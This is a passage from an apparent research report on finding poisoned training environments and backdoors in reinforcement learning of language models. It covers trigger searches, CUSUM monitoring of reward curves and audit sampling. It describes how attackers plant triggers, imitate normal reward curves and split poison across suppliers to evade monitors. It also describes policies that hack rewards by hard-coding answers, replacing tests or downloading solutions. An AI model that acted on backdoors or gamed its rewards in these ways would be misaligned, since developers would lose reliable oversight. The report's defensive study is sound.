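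A developer who tested only the skills being trained could miss the poisoning. The same Llama model's accuracy on classification and math tasks rose from 78.3 to 80.9 percent. Accuracy fell in only one of the five models, from 81.0 to 75.3 percent. Held-out evaluations therefore need to include safety tests even when the supplier provides only math problems.

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker more control than a supplier would normally have. They trained only on harmful requests and removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Restoring the penalty made little difference, and attacks on the Llama model still succeeded at least 87 percent of the time. But they did not test whether a few harmful requests mixed into a large, ordinary training set would have the same effect.

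### The chance that an evaluation contains the trigger

Evaluation prompts can miss a rare trigger for the same reason that random verifier tests can. If the trigger appears in a fraction *t* of the available prompts, the chance that at least one of *n* independently drawn prompts contains it is:

1 − (1 − *t*)^*n*

The three safety benchmarks in Guo and colleagues' main attack tests have 100, 313 and 400 text prompts, or 813 in total. The table shows the chance of finding a trigger in an evaluation of that size, and how many prompts would be needed for a 95 percent chance.

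| How common the trigger is | Chance that 813 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.97% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08% | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00008% | About 3 billion |

A trigger that is a random string or a long set of unusual instructions would be at least as rare as the last two rows assume. Running the evaluation at every checkpoint does not help, because the prompts are the same each time. An adaptive attacker can also search the public benchmarks and choose a trigger that none of them contains. *t* is then zero for those benchmarks, however many of their prompts the developer uses.

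Including the trigger in one prompt is not enough, either, because one more harmful response would hardly change the overall score. Suppose the model gives a harmful response to 5 percent of prompts without the trigger and 35 percent with it, roughly in line with the mean scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. If none of the 813 prompts contained the trigger, the expected number of harmful responses would be about 41, with a standard deviation of about 6. The trigger would have to appear in about 41 prompts, or one in 20, to raise the expected count by two standard deviations. A reviewer who reads individual responses might notice something odd with fewer triggered prompts.

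### Testing with the supplier's own tasks

The attacker has to put the trigger in tasks the policy will train on, so it may be common in the supplier's tasks even if it is almost absent from public benchmarks. If 200 of a supplier's 1,000 tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 14 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one poisoned task. The developer can hold out some of each supplier's tasks for evaluation, choosing them at random after delivery so that the supplier cannot provide a clean sample.

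The supplier's verifier would score these responses as normal, so the developer has to check for problems the verifier doesn't measure, such as harmful content, insecure code or unnecessary tool calls. The developer can also copy passages from the supplier's tasks into ordinary safety prompts and measure whether the model becomes less safe. At the rates assumed above, 100 harmful requests would produce about 5 harmful responses without the trigger and 35 with it. Running the same prompts on the model from before training would show how much of the change comes from the wording alone.

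No one has published a test of this method on a model with a backdoor learned through RLVR. The closest evidence is weak and concerns accidental flaws in tests. Zhang separated the held-out MBPP tasks by whether their original tests had accepted wrong programs before training. On the 47 tasks where they had, the model trained with the stricter tests finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. The overall average hid this difference. But Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60 percent of the gap, and the result did not clearly replicate in the two other model families.

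An attacker can also use a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on prompts containing various names for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", but never the words "Joe Biden". They then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97 percent of the time. A developer who searched the training data for "Joe Biden" would find nothing. Copying the supplier's passages might still reveal the backdoor, because the phrases used in training should also set it off.

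Copying single passages would probably miss a trigger made of several parts. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks that spread the trigger over a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The developer would have to recreate the whole sequence to see the behavior.

### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search looks for inputs that make the finished model behave unusually. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it causes. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, which often causes the model to repeat examples it memorized in training. It then collects phrases that recur in these outputs and tests whether any of these phrases sharply changes the model's responses and internal activity.

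The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. The search does not have to recover the exact trigger, since in the smallest models tested, one piece of a five-piece trigger set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses.

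Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors that had fixed triggers and came from supervised fine-tuning. In RLVR the model learns from its own responses, so it may memorize less of the task text. The researchers warn that an attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. A supplier could try this by adding tasks that contain near misses of the trigger and rewarding normal behavior on them.

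Hughes and colleagues tested ways to search for triggers on about 800 models with backdoors, also planted by fine-tuning. They assumed that the defender knows which behavior to look for but has no training data. Three methods that optimize a string step by step never recovered the planted trigger. These methods found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings show only that the model is vulnerable and don't prove that it was poisoned.

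A simpler method tested about 24,000 random vocabulary items and ranked them by how often they produced the behavior. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list, which a real defender could not do. With about 150 prompts per item, the search takes 3.6 million responses for each model, and trying every pair of items would mean testing 576 million candidates. The ranking is also meaningless when most candidates produce the behavior, as 97 percent of the random ones did in one model.

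A developer who suspects a particular environment can search for the trigger more easily, because the supplier's tasks are available. A list of candidate phrases taken from those tasks will probably include the trigger or something close to it. Long passages that many tasks share would be the first to try, and these would include Guo and colleagues' trigger. Nobody has yet tested this kind of search on RLVR backdoors.

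### Comparing with a model trained without the supplier

A developer can also train a second model without the suspect supplier's tasks and look for differences. Retraining can help trace a known behavior to its source, but like any other evaluation, it can miss an unknown one, because the two models may behave almost identically without the trigger. In Guo and colleagues' results, the safety scores of clean and poisoned models never differed by more than 0.6 points. Zhang's comparison, with five runs on each side, had a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The two experiments measured different things, but a gap of 0.6 points or less would be hard to distinguish from chance.

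Some backdoors change a model's benchmark scores even when the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned a matching clean model for each poisoned one. The two models' average scores on four general benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 points, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made responses more negative raised it. For most of the poisoned models, 10 percent of the training data was poisoned, five times the average share in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

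Comparing the models' internal activity may reveal more than comparing their answers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for any where their internal activity differs. A prompt close in meaning to the trigger can produce a difference, so the developer doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

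The test covered 518 groups of prompts, including a few on subjects close to the triggers. For eight planted backdoors, the ranking of the ten groups that differed most scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for relevance to the hidden behavior, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages about 0.02. The method produces a list of suspicious subjects to investigate, but does not prove that the model is poisoned. It also works with a public model as the starting point, so the developer may not need to repeat the whole training run.

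Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the poisoned model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. They report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar technique, although not against this detector. Backdoors that made responses more negative still worked in most of the smaller models, but those that suppressed refusals mostly failed, and the technique badly damaged an 8-billion-parameter model. Both techniques require control over how the model is trained, which an attacker who only supplies environments does not have.

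## Can reward curves show which environment or supplier is poisoned?

Training already produces a reward for every rollout, so checking rewards doesn't require the extra tests that held-out evaluations do. If a developer plots those rewards separately for each supplier, an unexplained rise in one supplier's curve may reveal a planted flaw before training ends.

Reward monitoring works best when the poison shifts a source's rewards by a large amount. It cannot show whether a particular reward is correct, and an attacker who knows what normal curves look like can try to imitate them. Most of the evidence comes from accidental verifier errors and errors that researchers injected. One team recorded the curves of deliberately poisoned runs but did not report testing a monitor that tracks each source separately.

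### What to record and what to expect

For every rollout, the developer logs the task, environment, supplier, training step and reward, plus features of the response such as its length, language, opening words and tool calls. The monitor then tracks, for each source, the mean reward, the spread of rewards within each group of rollouts, the share of groups in which rewards differ at all, and the frequency of each feature.

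A source's average reward should change gradually, because each update changes the policy only slightly. If the average jumps while the responses look the same as before, the scoring has probably changed, perhaps because the supplier updated a live verifier. The developer can check by rescoring some earlier responses.

The monitor also needs an expected curve, because rewards rise in healthy training too, at a different speed for each kind of task. The simplest is the average reward on similar tasks from other suppliers at the same stage of training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, a simulator that estimates how likely the policy is to solve each task correctly, exploit a loophole or do something else. The simulator learns from past runs how reinforcing a behavior on one task changes these probabilities on all the others.

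Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole, which let the policy either replace the test function or hard-code answers to visible examples. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts first exploited the loophole. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model.

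The experiments also show why a simpler forecast can fail. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point. Repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps, so a monitor should allow for a range of curves rather than a single one. Task orders chosen with the simulator delayed the halfway point by 96.6 percent on average, so a supplier's curve may look odd only because its tasks came late in training.

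The simulator can also rank tasks by how strongly they spread exploits to other tasks. For the highest-ranked task, the example response returned memorized answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. Such blatant hard-coding was at first less common than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but it came to dominate as training went on. However, the simulator learned from runs in which hidden tests and a detector had already labeled the exploits, and a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like doesn't have those labels.

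### Why the overall average hides a bad source

Suppose one source supplies 2 percent of the prompts, and a planted flaw raises that source's mean reward by 0.3. The overall mean then rises by 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006. To notice this, the developer would have to predict the overall mean to within a few thousandths.

The source's own curve shows the full 0.3 shift, but with more noise. If each training step uses 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, the source contributes about five prompts and 41 rollouts. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the 41 rewards were independent, their mean would have a standard error of at most 0.5 / √41, or about 0.08, and the shift would stand out in a single step.

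Rollouts of the same task are not independent, though. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses to math problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within the same group, which makes eight rollouts equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. At that rate, the source's 41 rollouts are equivalent to about 9, which raises the standard error to about 0.17. The shift is then only 1.8 standard errors in any one step.

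Xin measured the correlation of verifier errors, but the monitor depends on the correlation of rewards. The same data suggest that the two correlations are similar. For three of the four checkers, about 65 percent of groups had eight identical rewards, and the mean reward was about 0.26. Together, these figures imply a reward correlation between 0.48 and 0.77.

The correlation depends on the type of answer. For errors, it was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and other symbolic answers. To the extent that the correlation reflects the difficulty of each task, a monitor can subtract that difficulty, if it is known, and get a more precise estimate from the same 41 rollouts.

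### Adding up small deviations

A shift of 1.8 standard errors is not convincing in one step, but it is when it continues for ten. The standard tool for detecting this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. At each step *t*, the monitor calculates how far the source's mean reward is above its expected value, in standard errors, and calls this *z*ₜ. It then updates a running sum:

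*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. The constant *k*, called the slack, makes the sum fall back toward zero when deviations are small. In the example, *z* averages 1.8, so with a slack of 0.9 the sum grows by about 0.9 per step and reaches a threshold of 7 after eight or nine steps.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the more general form, in which each step adds the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after a change than before it. For normally distributed noise, this is equivalent to setting the slack to half the shift the developer wants to detect. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection.

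CUSUM can also estimate when a change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses it to find suspicious text in prompts, estimates the start of a change from the sum's last reset before the alarm. A developer can compare the estimated start of a change in rewards with the dates of the supplier's deliveries and software updates. A second sum with the sign reversed detects falling rewards, which matter because a supplier can also teach a behavior by rejecting correct answers that lack it.

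### Testing many sources at once

A large training run may have 1,000 sources to watch. If the developer checks every source at each step and flags any whose reward is more than three standard errors above its expected value, each clean source has a 0.13 percent chance of a false alarm per check. Across all the sources, that is about one false alarm per step and more than 1,300 over 1,000 steps.

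Raising the threshold to 4.75 standard errors reduces this to about one false alarm in 1,000 steps, but the poisoned source in the example would then take about 700 steps on average to cross it. CUSUM with a threshold of about 7 has a similar false-alarm rate and still detects the source in eight or nine steps, because it combines evidence across steps.

The table shows how the delay grows as the shift gets smaller. The delays come from a standard approximation for normally distributed noise, assuming one false alarm per million checks of a clean source and slack that the developer has set to suit each shift.

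| Rise in the source's mean reward | Standard errors per step | Average steps before the alarm | Tasks from the source by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.77 | 8 to 9 | About 43 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 64 | About 330 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 220 | About 1,100 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 1,130 | About 5,800 |

The last column matters most for small suppliers. With 1,000 equally large suppliers, each would supply about one task every four steps, and even a shift of 0.3 would take roughly 150 steps to detect.

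Watching more sources delays the alarm only slightly. *Trivium* (2026) explains that the threshold needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of checks, and the delay grows in proportion to the threshold. In the example, watching ten times as many sources would delay the alarm by about one and a half steps.

These figures assume that the expected curve is right, which is their weakest assumption. If a supplier's tasks are easier than similar ones, the deviation has the same sign at every step, and CUSUM adds it up as it would the effect of poison. With the settings in the example, any honest source that runs more than 0.15 above its expected reward will eventually raise an alarm. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would require expected curves accurate to about 0.01, which is unrealistic for most tasks. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026)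 also warns that noise in rewards can make such detectors unstable and slow.

### What faulty verifiers do to the curves

Egashira and colleagues describe three ways in which verifier errors changed training on their arithmetic task. In a delay, performance rises more slowly than normal but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off below normal. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost nothing. These patterns are in the true reward, which a perfect verifier calculated. A developer who has only the faulty verifier sees a different curve.

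When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the true reward plateaued. But by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every rollout earned full reward. To a developer watching the reward curve, this would look like a policy that had mastered the task unusually fast. The useful warning signs are a reward that rises too quickly and groups of rollouts whose rewards stop varying too early.

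A flaw affects the reward curve only if the policy learns to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing a specific three-word phrase. The table gives four examples. Conditional advantage is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be better than average before training.

| Phrase that earned reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
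|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The policy never learned to exploit "let me verify", so that flaw would have had little effect on the rewards. Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw also depends on the starting model. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word did not harm it. With the original models, the policy stopped exploiting the "python" flaw when the verifier rewarded the word only half the time. An attacker who rewards a behavior less often to keep the reward curve normal may therefore fail to teach it.

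Tracking features of the responses, such as their language, can expose problems that don't show up in the mean reward. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese, and another inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. The logged reward would have started near zero and then recovered, but the change in language would have been obvious.

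Wrong answer keys can have several measurable effects at once. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on problems where the key contained the model's own typical mistakes. The average training reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because the model already tended to give those answers. Its entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was 9 percent lower on average. After training, it scored 8 to 10 percent lower on math benchmarks than the model trained on correct keys, and its responses to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, were about 30 percent shorter.

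Every key in that experiment was wrong, so the effect on one small source would be harder to see. Still, the experiment shows that a high reward can be a bad sign. A developer who investigates only sources with low rewards would miss this kind of error.

The same flaw also produces different curves in different runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which ten runs used the same flawed judge and differed only in their random choices. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses, within about 170 steps. A source with a clean curve in one training run may still contain a flaw that shows up in another.

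### A backdoor with normal overall curves

Guo and colleagues published curves from the runs in which they planted a backdoor through the task text. Overall reward and entropy did not deviate significantly from clean training. The reward result is expected because the poisoned tasks made up only about 2 percent of the data. Even if their mean reward had risen from zero to one, the overall mean would have risen by only about 0.02.

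On the poisoned tasks, the spread of rewards fell as harmful behavior became more common. At first, some rollouts complied with the harmful request and earned the reward, while others refused and earned nothing. As refusals became rarer, the rewards became more alike.

A falling spread is ambiguous, however, because it also occurs when a policy masters an unpoisoned task. For rewards of 0 and 1 with mean *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as the success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent. The high spread at the start is also ambiguous. Guo and colleagues chose tasks with a high spread because the attack was about 31 percent less effective without this step, but developers also prefer such tasks because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards.

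A monitor that treated the 200 poisoned tasks as one source would have had 1,000 groups of rollouts, because training went through the data five times. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, that is enough to detect a lasting shift of about 0.06. If the supplier had mixed the poisoned tasks with 800 clean ones, the shift on the poisoned tasks would have had to be about twice as large to be detected, and the developer would have needed a much more accurate expected curve. Per-task curves avoid this dilution, but each would have only five groups of rollouts.

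### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor cannot tell from a training log whether accepted answers are right, no matter how long the run lasts, even if the monitor can also see the policy's parameters and gradients.

Two hypothetical training runs have the same starting model, tasks, verifier and random choices. Every response the verifier accepts in the clean run is correct, but some it accepts in the flawed run are wrong. At the first step, both runs select the same task and the policy writes the same response, because neither choice depends on whether the answer is correct. The verifier gives both responses the same reward, so the algorithm makes the same update. Both runs then begin the next step with identical models, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

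The two records are therefore identical, and any monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm in both runs or in neither. If the random choices vary, the records still have the same probability distribution, so the monitor is as likely to raise a false alarm on the clean run as it is to detect the flawed one.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not show which ones. If the right and wrong responses among them were swapped, the record would stay the same. A monitor would therefore reach the same conclusion about a given response, and that conclusion would be wrong in one of the two cases. Moya and colleagues extend this argument to automatic corrections. No method that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer right ones. For example, a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the policy moves but doesn't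 determine whether it moves toward correct answers.

The proof assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct response. Letting the verifier reject some correct responses would not make the problem easier, because it only adds possibilities that the monitor must account for. The most important assumption is that nobody knows anything else about the tasks, so any accepted response might be wrong. The result rules out a monitor that works for every possible pattern of errors, but some monitors could still work on some tasks.

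### Expectations from outside the record

The proof compares clean and flawed runs that share a verifier, but a developer looking for poison usually needs to find out whether the supplier's verifier behaves like an honest one. Tampering can change the recorded rewards. To notice the difference, the developer has to know what rewards an honest verifier would have given. That knowledge comes from other suppliers' tasks, earlier runs or an understanding of the subject.

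Moya and colleagues point to a similar situation in power grid security, where defenders use models of how the grid operates to identify which scenarios would cause harm. Training has no equally precise model. An electrical engineer can check meter readings against physical laws, but no law determines how fast a language model should learn a new set of programming problems.

Such expectations therefore narrow the possible explanations but don't show which one is correct. Suppose a source has a mean reward of 0.9 while similar sources average 0.6. Its verifier may be too lenient, but the tasks may also be easier, or the policy may have seen them before. Monitoring rewards can help decide which sources to audit first, but somebody still has to check whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training itself.

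### An attacker who imitates normal curves

A supplier who knows that the developer compares mean rewards can offset the poison's effect on the mean by choosing harder tasks. Suppose the policy normally solves 60 percent of tasks of a certain type. The supplier chooses tasks of that type of which the policy solves only 50 percent, and rigs the verifier to accept one in five wrong answers. The mean reward is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as the developer expects.

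The supplier then has to keep the curve normal as the policy changes. It could rehearse by training a small public model on the poisoned tasks and adjusting the tasks until the curve looks normal. Deng and colleagues were able to predict a larger model from a smaller one, which suggests that this could work. But they found that task order, learning rate and the number of rollouts change the curve, and suppliers don't usually know these settings. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their training settings, comparison groups and alarm thresholds private.

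A supplier has easier ways to stay below the threshold. Poisoning the first delivery creates no jump, and a shift smaller than the slack (0.15 in the example) will rarely set off the alarm. The supplier can also sell the poisoned tasks through 20 companies. If each company provides ten of the 200 tasks and training uses the data five times, each source has only 50 groups of rollouts, barely enough to detect a shift of 0.3.

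The connection between reward and behavior is harder to hide. If the poison works through the reward, responses with the planted behavior must receive more reward on average than other responses to the same task, because GRPO learns from those differences. The differences remain in the supplier's data even when the mean reward looks normal. For each common phrase, tool call or type of response, the monitor can calculate the average advantage of the responses that contain it and compare this with the same average on other suppliers' tasks. In Guo and colleagues' attack, refusals would have stood out because they received no reward on the poisoned tasks, and ordinary math problems give a model little reason to refuse.

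This comparison has to happen early, because the difference disappears once nearly every response contains the planted behavior and few are left without it to compare. It also works only for features that the developer logs, and a phrase may be too rare to produce a reliable average. A behavior can also help with the task itself, as "to the result" did in the arithmetic task, so a positive advantage doesn't prove tampering. If the poison leaves the rewards unchanged, no reward statistic will detect it directly.

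## How likely is a random audit to find a poisoned environment?

Reward statistics can help an auditor choose which supplier to examine, but the training record alone is not enough to determine whether an accepted answer is right. Someone has to inspect tasks or responses directly, and there are usually too many to inspect them all. The chance that a random audit finds poison depends on how much of the material is poisoned, how many items the auditor inspects, and how often the auditor recognizes poison. An audit of 150 tasks will probably find poison that affects 2 percent of a dataset, but it has only a 3 percent chance of finding poison that affects 1 task in 5,000.

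These probabilities come from arithmetic. The experiments and audits in this section cover accidental flaws or loopholes that researchers chose to study, and none involved a malicious supplier.

### The detection probability

Let *f* be the share of items that are poisoned and *s* the auditor's sensitivity, which is the probability that the auditor recognizes a poisoned item. One randomly chosen item reveals the poison with probability *fs*. As with random tests of a verifier, *n* independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − *fs*)^*n*, so the chance of detection is:

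*P* = 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*n*

The table shows how many audits give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned item.

| Share poisoned | Auditor's sensitivity | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 2% | 50% | 299 |
| 2% | 10% | 1,497 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 1,497 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 2,995 |

Only the product *fs* matters, so an auditor who misses half of the poisoned environments they audit needs about twice as many audits as one who misses none. Veterinary authorities use the same formula to plan surveys for rare infections. In *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, the European Food Safety Authority checked a survey designed to detect a tapeworm present in 1 percent of animals. The survey needed 383 samples if the test detected 78 percent of infections, and 393 at a more cautious 76 percent.

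A clean audit puts a likely upper limit on the share of poisoned tasks but doesn't show that there are none. If a perfect auditor inspects 300 random tasks and finds nothing, the developer can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the tasks are poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000 tasks, that still allows nearly 1,000 poisoned ones, about five times as many as Guo and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

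Sensitivity, *s*, is the hardest number to determine. Developers can estimate it by hiding their own poisoned tasks among the audited ones, but the result applies only to the kinds of poison they thought of. An adaptive attacker will look for a kind that auditors don't recognize. For that kind, *s* is close to zero, and more audits of the same type will not help. Using models as auditors makes large samples practical, but models also flag many clean items, so people have to review the flagged ones.

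The formula assumes that the auditor might draw the same item twice. When the auditor draws each item at most once from *N* tasks, of which *d* are poisoned, a perfect auditor misses the poison with probability:

(*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

For an imperfect auditor who inspects a small part of the dataset, the chance of detection is close to 1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)^*d*. The difference from the simpler formula matters only for small datasets. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) gives the example of a shipment of 100 animals, 10 of them infected. An inspector with a perfect test needs to sample 25 animals for a 95 percent chance of finding an infected one, whereas the simpler formula gives 29.

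### A fixed amount of poison in a growing dataset

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tasks rather than a fixed share, the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows, so an audit has to check more tasks to have the same chance of finding one. The figures in the table are for 200 poisoned tasks and a 95 percent chance of detection.

| Tasks in the dataset | Share poisoned | Audits by a perfect auditor | Audits by one who recognizes half |
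|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | About 150 | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 | About 30,000 |

A perfect auditor has to inspect about 1.5 percent of the dataset, whatever its size. Two hundred poisoned tasks were enough in Guo and colleagues' datasets, but it is unknown whether they would be enough in a much larger dataset of a million tasks.

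The worst case for the developer is a single bad environment among many. If a perfect auditor inspects *k* of 500 environments, the chance of finding the bad one is *k*/500, so a 95 percent chance requires 475 audits.

How the developer spreads inspections across environments can matter more than how many tasks it inspects. Suppose each of the 500 environments contains 200 tasks, and every task in one of them is poisoned. An auditor who inspects 1,500 tasks chosen at random across all the environments has a 95 percent chance of finding the poison, compared with 1.5 percent if the same number of tasks comes from seven or eight complete environments.

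Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction for intermediate cases. The auditor multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *b* is the number of tasks audited per environment, and *ρ* measures how similar tasks in the same environment are, from 0 to 1. With ten tasks per environment and a *ρ* of 0.2, *D* is 2.8, so the number of audits needed rises from 149 to about 420. If every environment is either wholly clean or wholly poisoned, *ρ* is 1, and auditing ten tasks from one environment gives no more information than auditing one.

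One program often scores every task in an environment, so a developer with 500 environments could read all 500 scoring programs and sample only the tasks, answers and tests.

### Auditing environments and auditing rollouts

An auditor can inspect the environment (its code, tests, answers and task text) or the rollouts (what the policy did and what the verifier rewarded).

| Audit | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
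|---|---|---|
| Environment | Wrong answers, weak tests and hidden conditions in the code, even if no response has triggered them | Which flaws the policy will exploit, and how outside services will behave during training |
| Rollouts | Behavior that training is reinforcing, including exploits that nobody anticipated | Flaws that the policy has not yet triggered |

An environment audit can take place before training, when the poison has done no damage, whereas a rollout audit becomes more likely to succeed as the damage grows. Suppose 2 percent of rollouts come from poisoned tasks, and the planted behavior appears in 10 percent of those. Then 0.2 percent of all rollouts show the behavior, and a perfect auditor needs to check about 1,500 random rollouts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Once the behavior appears in 90 percent of the rollouts from poisoned tasks, 165 are enough.

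Developers already use both kinds of audit against accidental flaws. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training the models of that name, describes agents that repeatedly attack the environments before training and audits of rollouts throughout the run. When another model confirms that a rollout is an exploit, the system sets that rollout's reward to zero before calculating the group's advantages. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of rollouts. That figure excludes exploits the checks missed, and even if the true rate were 2 percent, an attack the size of Guo and colleagues' could fit within it.

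Rollout audits can also find faults that a reader of the code would miss. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model, reports auditing complete rollouts for signs such as tampering with the evaluator or high reward for very little work. Some tasks required the model to analyze images through an outside service without a working key, and the verifier rewarded plausible made-up answers. Most of the exploits came from defects like this in the tasks and evaluation software.

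### What the Avalon-M1 audits found

The most detailed account of audits during a training run is in an appendix to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. They examined between 10,000 and 100,000 of the model's attempts every one to three days.

The researchers chose attempts deliberately, not at random. Programs screened the records for impossible results, crashes, suspicious tool calls and large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score. For the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment, they also reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. Over the whole run, they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table lists the faults that most directly affected rewards, and some environments had several.

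| Fault | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer | A failed submission returns the names of the hidden tests | 60 |
| Wrong scores or broken tasks | The reference answer is wrong or the task is impossible | 34 |
| A constant answer scores well | Printing "error" for every input earns 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| The submission delegates the work | A server supposedly written in Rust starts one written in Python | 15 |
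| The solution is within reach | In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the repository still contains the finished code | 14 |
| The reward favors the wrong behavior | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| The model judge fails | The judge times out or gives no verdict | 11 |
| The submission contains stored answers | A compiler looks up outputs recorded in advance | 2 |

The remaining fixes mostly concerned crashes, repeated submissions and agents interfering with each other. Some of these faults also distort training, because if a technical failure makes an environment return a reward of zero, the policy learns from it as though the attempt had been bad.

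Zarov and colleagues had audited the environments before training, but they first found many kinds of fault in rollouts rather than in code review. Repairs also moved the problem elsewhere. After the researchers removed later versions of the code from the repositories in one environment, the model downloaded the solution from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An audit done before a repair is therefore weak evidence about the repaired environment.

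These faults were accidental, and the audits were meant to catch exploits by the policy, not sabotage by the supplier. Checking top scores and repeated scores works well against exploits that raise the score. A planted behavior that appears in attempts with ordinary scores could escape those checks, so a developer worried about sabotage by suppliers also needs to read a random sample of attempts.

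Common faults also make rare poison harder to recognize. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that estimated about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be broken. At that rate, auditing nine random tasks is enough for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault. But if 2 percent of the tasks are also poisoned, an audit of 149 tasks can be expected to turn up about 45 accidental faults and three planted ones, and the planted ones may look just like the others.

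### Choosing audit rates when suppliers respond to them

A supplier may behave differently if it expects an audit. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether someone is obeying a rule they might gain by breaking. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the other side to behave legally. A developer can therefore deter poisoning without catching every poisoned environment, as long as the supplier expects to lose more than it gains by trying.

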